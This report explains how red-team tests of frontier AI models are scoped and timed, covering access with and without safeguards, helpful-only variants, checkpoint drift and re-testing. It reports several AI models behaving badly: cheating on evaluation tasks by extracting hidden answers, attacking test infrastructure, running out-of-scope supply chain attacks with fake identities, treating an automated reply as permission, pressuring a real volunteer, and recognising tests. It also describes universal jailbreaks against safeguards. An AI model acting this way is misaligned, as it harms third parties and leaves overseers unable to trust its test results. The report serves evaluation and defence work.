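# Scoping and Timing Red-Team Tests of Frontier AI Models

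## What a red-team engagement is and what decides its reach

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or probing a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games. In *Kriegsspiel*, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. In simulations the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. AI developers now apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

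People in the field disagree about how much "red teaming" covers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress-testing specific safeguards. It uses other terms when outside laboratories measure a model's abilities or when subject experts try the model on problems from their own field. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used the term more loosely, giving red teaming four purposes, only one of which was stress-testing. Another was discovering new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes answer, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. Majumdar and colleagues go much further and want red teams to question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all.

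This report uses the wide sense, without that last extension. A red team is any group of people, or any automated system, that attacks or probes a model to find harmful abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. An engagement is one agreed piece of such work, with a set target, access, period and rules. Those terms limit what the team can find, and seeing why requires a basic understanding of how developers build a model.

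### From pre-training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can filter out some dangerous material as they do so. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run the data through the model for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

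Post-training refines the base model. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify, such as correct sums or working code. This stage includes safety training and has produced much of the recent gain in ability. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, saving versions, called checkpoints or snapshots, as they go. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do.

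The developer then builds a system around the model, with a chat interface, web access, content filters and often a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The release candidate is the checkpoint and safeguard settings that the developer intends to ship. The developer's own staff often use a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and keeps updating it, so the test target keeps changing.

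### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are everything that stops misuse. They sit in several places at once because each layer has holes that the next may cover. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a fairly typical set, the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026.

- Trained refusals are part of the model itself. Developers teach them in post-training, partly by collecting attacks that worked and training the model to turn them down. Developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game with attackers.
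- Live classifiers are separate programs that read what the user types and what the model writes, and block what looks dangerous. Some watch the model's internal activity while it computes.
- Monitoring takes in longer stretches of use. Software and staff search past conversations for abuse. For agents, a monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and halt an action that nobody authorised.
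- Account enforcement acts on the user. Developers ban accounts or restrict them, and OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk.

A tester who gets a refusal learns that some layer stopped the request, but not what the model would have written otherwise, and possibly not which layer stopped it. A developer can switch off classifiers, monitoring and account bans for a red team. Refusals are harder to remove because they are built into the weights, so the developer has to train the model further to produce a separate helpful-only variant, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The production configuration, by contrast, is the model with the safeguards, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools that ordinary users get. Account enforcement also causes problems for outsiders who test without an agreement,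 because a competent red teamer behaves much like an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that such enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own red team usually sees a model first. Ahmad and colleagues consider internal teams useful for early observations that help guide outside testers, and for work that outsiders can't do because of trade secrets or legal problems. Contracted experts bring knowledge the developer lacks. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, and OpenAI has brought in people who know medicine, law or the politics of a region.

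Several non-profit organisations specialise in this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, and SecureBio tests knowledge that bears on biological weapons. They are independent, with some qualifications. METR, for example, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a newer arrangement, announced in September 2026, evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with access much like that of its employees. Accenture also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms, and NPR found no mention of the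 possible conflict in either company's press release.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, tests the most advanced ones, often before launch. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed by the Trump administration in June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five of the largest US developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

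The American centre is small, and its position is unsettled. It receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It recently changed its name again and now goes by CAISSI, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Pre-release access also depends on politics. The Trump administration for a time asked American developers not to give unreleased models to UK AISI, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

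The European Commission released its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models and must give them adequate access. This requirement does not apply if a model is already proven comparably safe or if the developer cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

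### What an engagement can set out to learn

A red team can test what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Each needs a separate set-up. OpenAI's tests of Astra include all three.

To measure ability, OpenAI had Astra build attacks from known software vulnerabilities on a benchmark called ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. The company worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it made a new set from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra had the looser settings that OpenAI reserves for vetted security defenders, so the results measure the model's skill but are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from it.

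OpenAI then tested safeguards with its collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI assembled the attacks itself, and an outsider with a new idea might succeed more often. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red teaming to check the improvement, according to Astra's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards.

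Behaviour needs a different kind of test, because the tester has to give the model a chance to misbehave without asking it to. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

It is less clear how much we can conclude from the zero. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found Astra showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Forkast also reports that UK AISI saw Astra carry out software supply chain attacks in simulated environments, which included inventing fake identities. Two organisations can form rather different impressions of the same model's conduct, depending on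 the situations they build.

### One flaw, five engagements

To see how scope affects what a red team finds, suppose a developer is about to release a model with one dangerous skill: it can break into a common brand of control software for water-treatment plants if it has a terminal in which to run and correct its own code. The model picked up this skill in the last month of post-training and succeeds in about one attempt in 200. The developer's classifier blocks plain requests for this kind of help. Five teams look for dangerous cyber abilities. Each lacks just one thing it needs, and each reports finding none.

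When a consultancy tests a model with the safeguards on, a classifier may block its requests before the model can answer. The test then measures the classifier, and the consultants would be wrong to conclude that the model can't help with attacks on infrastructure. Any such ability is still available to the developer's own staff if they use the model without the classifier, and to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across nearly all prohibited requests in a domain.

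A university group tests with the safeguards off, but its checkpoint is six weeks older than the release candidate and does not yet have the skill. Ahmad and colleagues warn more generally that early access can yield results that are obsolete once the developer updates the system.

A non-profit evaluator has a terminal and the right checkpoint without safeguards, and it tries the water-plant task 60 times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1/200 and *n* = 60, this is about 0.74, so the evaluator will see no successes roughly three times out of four. With 600 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 5%.

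Suppose a security firm has the budget for thousands of attempts, but its brief (the instructions and background it received at the start) mentions only web browsers, phones and cloud servers. The firm won't test attacks on water plants, either because nobody there thinks of them or because they are outside the job.

A government institute asks a model about attacking water treatment plants thousands of times, but through a chat window with no tools. The model writes an attack program that contains a mistake, and it cannot run the program, read the error message and try again. The institute's specialists judge the output about as useful as a textbook.

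All five reports are honest, but each is a false negative if a reader takes it to mean that the model cannot attack a water plant, because the testers missed a danger that was there. Whether a result is a false negative depends on the question it is used to answer. The consultancy's finding is decent evidence that the classifier stops plain requests, and the university group's finding is correct for the checkpoint it tested.

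The five clean reports came from independent organisations, but together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. To find what these teams missed, a team would have needed the final checkpoint, the safeguards off, a terminal, enough attempts and a reason to think of water plants, all in the same engagement, and no team had all of these. Another five engagements on the same terms would add very little evidence.

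Unlike the reader of this example, real organisers don't know in advance which flaw they are missing. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, and that bugs often escape red teams with limited access or resources. They report that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can each change the outcome significantly. Some researchers doubt that red teaming gives reproducible results.

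Positive findings need the same attention to conditions. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyberattack test. The test is a simulated company network that took five months to build. The models ran without the usual safeguards against helping with attacks, and the network had no human defenders. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true, because the institute measured the model's ability and OpenAI described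 what customers can get the released product to do.

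## Testing with safeguards off and with safeguards on

An organiser has to decide early whether the testers will work with the model on its own, as UK AISI did in Zero Energy, or with the product that customers get. Only some safeguards can simply be switched off, which complicates the choice.

### Classifiers off, or refusals gone

If a developer switches off only classifiers, monitoring and account bans, the weights don't change, so the tester works with the same model that customers will use, including its trained refusals. Google offered this kind of access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters off.

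Removing the model's refusals as well requires different weights. A developer can leave the safety examples out of post-training, or train the finished model further on examples in which it complies. Either method produces a helpful-only model. OpenAI also calls such models "railfree", sometimes in one field only, as with the "bio-railfree" Astra it gave to SecureBio. It has given other testers checkpoints with "reduced refusals", a term that implies some refusals may remain.

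A tester who compares the same model with and without classifiers can attribute any difference in results to the classifiers. Results from a helpful-only variant are harder to interpret, because the change in training may have altered the model's skill as well as its willingness to help, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

### How a variant can understate the danger

The most obvious problem with testing with safeguards off is that the model may still refuse requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the content filters off. On one set of biology tasks for agents, the model still refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

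Evaluators often correct for this by leaving refused questions out of the score, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful, because models tend to refuse the questions closest to dangerous work, and these may be harder or easier than the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures: 48.4% unadjusted and 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. If the adjustment simply drops the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions (1 − 48.4/63.5). Its score without refusals could then be anywhere from 48%, if it would have got all of those wrong, to 72%, if it would have got them all right. Even the lowest figure is above OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, so the refusals don't affect the conclusion here, but they would if the warning level were 60%.

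A helpful-only model avoids most of this but may be less capable. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on several advanced biology tests, and the helpful-only version did not consistently score higher.

| Test | OpenAI's provisional warning level | Standard Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicting which animal cells certain bat viruses can enter (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
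| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The gaps between the versions' scores are small and may be noise. The standard model did better on the protein test, and OpenAI used that higher score, which seems right for estimating the most a model can do. None of the scores reached the warning level, so the choice of version did not matter this time.

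A developer that wants a helpful-only model also has to train, check and host a model that it will never sell. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions without mitigations are non-standard and need their own technical resources, and that developers may not train them by default. An organiser who asks for one a week before testing starts will probably get either nothing or a version made from an older checkpoint.

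### OpenAI's four types of access

Ahmad and colleagues set out four types of access that a developer can give red teamers, with what speaks for and against each.

| Access | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model or snapshot without mitigations | Can guide the first rounds of post-training and reveal abilities as they emerge | Harder to use and less helpful, so it generally does not show full ability; safety unlike the product's; needs extra engineering |
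| Unreleased model with some mitigations | Lets testers try refusals, and abilities that came from post-training; can guide early work on classifiers and other system-level safeguards | Safety unlike the product's |
| Unreleased model with model-level and system-level mitigations | Lets testers try some of the system-level safeguards as well as abilities from post-training | May still differ from the product, for example by lacking account enforcement or the means to detect and respond to abuse |
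| Released product | Has the full set of production safeguards, and any tools that come with the product | Findings arrive after users already have access |

The trade-off is mostly between realism and time to prevent misuse. Only the released product has every safeguard working as it will in practice, but by then a tester can no longer prevent the first misuse.

The list is from November 2024, and its first entry is an unfinished model. Much of the weakness that Ahmad and colleagues describe in that model comes from missing post-training. A helpful-only model in the current sense has been post-trained to be skilled and obedient but not to refuse. It therefore gives a better, though still imperfect, estimate of ability than an unfinished model. Ahmad and colleagues put such work outside their four types, noting that thorough elicitation may require deeper access.

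### Three numbers from one model

Suppose a developer collects 100 harmful tasks, such as writing a working attack on a particular piece of software, and tries them on one model in three conditions. A variant without safeguards completes 60. The production configuration completes 2 when testers ask plainly. It completes 45 when experts spend a week attacking it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

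The 60% figure is an estimate of what the model can do for someone unrestricted by safeguards, such as one of the developer's own staff, a thief who has copied the weights, or a stranger with a universal jailbreak. The developer can conclude from it that the model needs strong safeguards and that the weights need protection.

The 2% figure applies to an ordinary user who gives up after a refusal, and the 45% figure to a skilled and patient attacker. The 45% is the reason to delay the release. The safeguards remove 97% of the model's harmful ability for the casual user (58 of 60 tasks) but only 25% for the expert (15 of 60). Given these figures, I would expect a sensible developer to repair the safeguards and repeat the attack before a general release, or to sell only to vetted customers in the meantime.

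To see what a developer loses by measuring just one condition, compare this model with two others.

| Invented model | No safeguards | Production, plain requests | Production, expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: able, with weak safeguards | 60% | 2% | 45% |
| B: able, with strong safeguards | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| C: barely able | 3% | 2% | 3% |

A developer that sends only plain requests to the production configuration can't tell the three models apart. One that tests only without safeguards can't tell A from B, so it may ship A or needlessly hold back B. One that runs only the expert attack sees almost no difference between B and C, even though B becomes dangerous once someone finds a better jailbreak and C would be fairly harmless even if someone stole its weights.

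If time is short, the test without safeguards should usually come first. Safeguards can only reduce what a model can do, so a low score without them, like C's, makes the other tests much less urgent. A low score with safeguards on doesn't show that the model itself lacks the ability. This reasoning depends on the variant without safeguards showing what the model can do. If the experts attacking model A's production configuration had completed 65 tasks, more than the variant did, the developer would know that the variant had understated the model's ability.

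### What outside testers have received

Outside testers of the largest models now often get versions with and without safeguards. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing, organisations that tested cybersecurity and biosafety for GPT-5 had both. OpenAI also gave a panel of subject experts a helpful-only model for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on its own. The experts tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, a comparison that refusals would have made impossible.

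For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both UK AISI and CAISI a representative launch checkpoint and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber specialists worked with launch versions of the model and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when they met a refusal. Most of what they saw therefore came from a model close to the product, and refusals did not stop the testing. In biology, CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5's helpful-only model and found no sign of a broad increase in abilities relevant to national security.

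In June 2026 METR reported that it had received API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version. METR still could not say how capable the model was, mainly because it cheated on METR's software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual measure is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Removing safeguards solves the problem of refusals, but it does not stop a model from cheating on the test.

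SecureBio's access grew within months. For GPT-5.5, it had early checkpoints with the filters off. For Astra, it had an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a bio-railfree checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards, and could use whichever suited the task. It ran knowledge tests on the ordinary checkpoint and left refused questions out of the scores. It used the bio-railfree checkpoint for agent tasks such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, where that checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

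### When the model fails and the classifier holds

OpenAI had expert red teamers try to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, using prompts at the boundary of what the company's policy allows. With sustained effort, the experts could get the model itself to produce answers that it should have refused. But a separate classifier, a reasoning model that checks whether an exchange is dangerous, identified the high-priority jailbreaks. In the final launch configuration, the safeguards blocked every severe jailbreak that the red-team campaigns had found and verified.

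Testing the model alone would have shown that determined experts could defeat it, while testing only the final configuration would have shown that the attacks failed, but not that this depended entirely on the classifier. The developer needs both results because if it later loosens the classifier in response to customer complaints about blocked requests, the model's refusals will not make up for the change against a skilled attacker.

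The classifier caught the jailbreaks that these experts found, but it may not catch others. An attacker who knows about the classifier will look for a method that gets past both it and the model, so multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would be wrong. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get through. In cyber testing for the same launch, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak.

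### One model, two products: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic went further than most in separating the model from the product when it released one set of weights in two forms in June 2026, both described in a single system card (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 has the safeguards for certain high-risk fields lifted and is available only to vetted partners, beginning with members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5, which is for the general public, has additional classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work on building frontier AI.

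When one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The standard API returns a block and the reason for it, unless the developer has set up a fallback. An outside tester who used the Fable 5 app to measure hacking skill would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own results show this pattern. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A careless reader could take Fable 5's result as evidence that the new weights are no more dangerous than the old ones.

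Anthropic avoids this by choosing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for each evaluation and marking which one it used. For biological and chemical weapons, it judges the ability of the weights. It treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It concluded that the model does not cross the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts. But it called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and it believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

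A developer judges the safeguarded product after testing the model's unprotected abilities. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers that restrict frontier biological research and began a trusted-access scheme for vetted scientists. It believes these measures significantly reduce the risk, but that a sophisticated state making a determined effort would still have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It doubts that states are currently making this a priority. Testing only Fable 5, with its classifiers on, could not have raised this concern, because stolen weights would not come with the classifiers.

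Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model. It responds to prompts about prohibited uses much as earlier Claude models do, so some trained refusals remain and its scores may fall short of what the weights can do. Anthropic separately gives outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training. Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break according to Anthropic's own assessment, which draws on both internal and outside red teams.

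### Astra with its classifiers off

Classifiers can also hide what a model does on its own initiative. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off, and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with no live systems, Astra completed a supply chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

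The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

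OpenAI found the opposite order in its own hacking exercises, where GPT-5.6 Sol, also without its production safeguards, misbehaved far more often than Astra. Classifiers can't explain the reversal. More likely, the two tests offered different temptations, and Astra had learned to resist one much better than the other. According to the institute, the main weakness of its results is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation.

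The institute acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released Astra would do it. Repeating the same simulations with the classifiers on would measure how much they reduce the rate. Even if the new rate were very low, the first test would still be useful, because the model's own inclination matters wherever the classifiers are absent or miss something. The institute suggested that sandboxes and monitoring might also be necessary to prevent harm.

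### The case against safeguard-free access

Developers have reasons to limit outside access to helpful-only models. A helpful-only model is the most dangerous version of a model, and each outside tester adds accounts and computers through which somebody could misuse it. OpenAI gives assessors public or production-ready models by default and requires strict security measures for deeper access.

The danger is smaller if testers work through an API, as METR did, because the weights stay with the developer. Someone who stole a tester's login could use the model only until the developer cut them off. The variant would still be an extra file worth stealing from the developer's servers. But a thief with the ordinary weights could train the refusals away, so not making the variant gives a developer little lasting protection.

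A second worry is that the test itself may do harm, as one nearly did in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with the developers' classifiers off and open internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

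The institute acknowledged that its own set-up had partly enabled this. In response, it tightened control over internet access, introduced live monitoring, and went on testing with classifiers off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the Astra simulations touched no live systems and that all the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. Tightening containment while leaving classifiers off seems right, because containment can make a dangerous test safer without changing what it measures about the model, though an agent without internet access may achieve less than a real attacker would.

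Results from tests with safeguards off describe a model that no customer can buy, which limits what they show about real attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in Zero Energy, but that rate is not an estimate of the odds of a break-in at a real company. The test had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which it was easier than reality: some of Windows' protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. A real attacker would also have to get past the product's safeguards and monitoring. In other respects the test may have understated what the models can do, since the institute thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results.

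But safeguards change, and they fail. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer also needs to know what a model can do before deciding how much protection to build. Based on tests of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI classed the model as Critical for cybersecurity under its framework for severe risks, then strengthened the safeguards to match.

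## Which version of the model to test

SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card. The checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model and report any differences. This gap between the version testers get and the version customers get is called checkpoint drift. Organisers have to plan for it even when the weights barely change, because the rest of the system changes too.

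### What changes between a test and a launch

Developers usually continue training a model after red teaming begins. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that an early version of the speech model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of cases, and the deployed version in 98%. Correct handling of questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, rose from 60% to 84%. Testing only the early version would have substantially understated how well the deployed model handled these requests.

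A model's abilities change less predictably from one snapshot to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some snapshots did better on tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore counted every snapshot's scores in its final assessment. This doesn't work for safeguards, because one snapshot's refusals don't protect the users of another.

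A developer can change the system prompt without retraining the model. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied partly on extra instructions in the prompt to stop agents from overwriting users' work, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Someone testing one of those models without these instructions would probably have seen it overwrite more work than it did for customers.

Classifier thresholds are just as easy to change. A classifier typically scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it intends to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users. Some classifiers read a model's internal activity. OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the patterns differ, so further training of a single model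 could also make its classifiers less accurate.

Finally, the reasoning setting affects both the model's ability and how often it refuses harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests at low effort or with extended thinking switched off. It also scored lower on a benchmark of command-line tasks at low effort (55.1%) than at maximum effort (65.4%). Testing only at maximum effort may therefore overestimate how often the model will refuse harmful requests from many customers, while testing only at low effort will probably underestimate its skill. The highest setting isn't always the strongest. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum.

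### Early or late

Early testing leaves time for slow repairs. Red teamers started on GPT-4o in early March 2024 and continued until late June. When the model was found to occasionally imitate users' voices, OpenAI built a separate classifier that cuts off any voice not on an approved list. It also turned the red teamers' findings into automated tests and, in some cases, into synthetic data. Developers change the model in response to successful early red teaming, so the results go out of date.

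A late test covers a version close to the product, but leaves the developer with poor options if it finds a serious problem. The developer can delay the launch, ship with a known weakness, or quickly change a prompt or classifier, perhaps without time to check the change. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the best design depends on the needs of the particular model.

### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

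GPT-5.5 is an example of what can go wrong with a late fix. According to OpenAI, UK AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards before launch and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI was supposed to check them, but the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI published the system card before this was resolved.

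OpenAI also ran campaigns in which outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's changes stopped the attacks those experts found. But it doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak, and OpenAI gave no separate result for that attack on the launch configuration. The public therefore had OpenAI's word that the final safeguards were stronger, but no independent check by UK AISI, which had beaten the earlier ones.

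The lack of a check doesn't mean that the fix failed, but testing of the next model suggests that blocking UK AISI's particular jailbreak would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were secure. In several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain every time, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. UK AISI had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, so these times are not an estimate of how long a criminal would need.

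Repairs stop specific attacks. During the first internal campaign, OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. Replaying an old attack takes little effort and is worth doing, but it measures resistance only to that attack.

### Which versions outside testers have had

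Developers have given outsiders anything from a single early checkpoint to a series of versions over several months. The GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 entries below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles quotations from system cards and METR's reports. Claude did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, so these entries are less certain than the others.

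| Model | Testers | Versions they had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 external red teamers | Many snapshots, from early checkpoints to final candidates |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before release |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Microsoft's AI red team | Multiple checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | Apollo Research | Checkpoints from 24 and 26 January |
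| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | UK AISI | An early snapshot, with a later comparison to the final model |

GPT-4o had the most thorough testing arrangement. OpenAI began with 10 red teamers on unfinished checkpoints, who could hold only single-turn conversations. It then brought in 30 people to test early safeguards, and 65 for each of the last two phases. In the final phase they talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app, as customers would. Each phase could catch problems that could not appear in the previous version, such as those in long conversations or generated images. This approach requires the organiser to keep testers available for months and pay them to repeat some work.

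METR was in a much weaker position with GPT-4.5. It had access to one earlier checkpoint for only a week, so its findings describe that checkpoint, and readers have to judge for themselves how far they apply to the product. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release, which left OpenAI little time for more than small fixes. METR later had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed most of the doubt about whether the tested weights matched the released ones.

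A second checkpoint doesn't help much if testers can't learn much from it. Apollo had two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 within three days, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment and agreed with Anthropic that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

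UK AISI handled Opus 4.6 better. It mainly tested a snapshot, found no cases of the model sabotaging AI safety research in its scenarios, and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. A short check like this makes an early result much more useful.

### Re-testing the release candidate

An organiser can get most of the benefits of both early and late testing by doing the full test early and repeating a small part of it on the release candidate. The procedure has six steps.

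1. Record an identifier for the whole test target. It should cover the weights, system prompt, classifiers and their thresholds, reasoning setting and tools. A product name isn't enough. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI scored three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant separately: the original, a May update and a June update.

2. Run the full test early and save the prompts, attacks, answers and grading instructions. Then choose a fixed subset to repeat. It should include every attack that worked, but also a random sample of requests that the early version handled safely. If the subset contains only the early version's failures, the release candidate can't score worse and will probably look better by luck alone.

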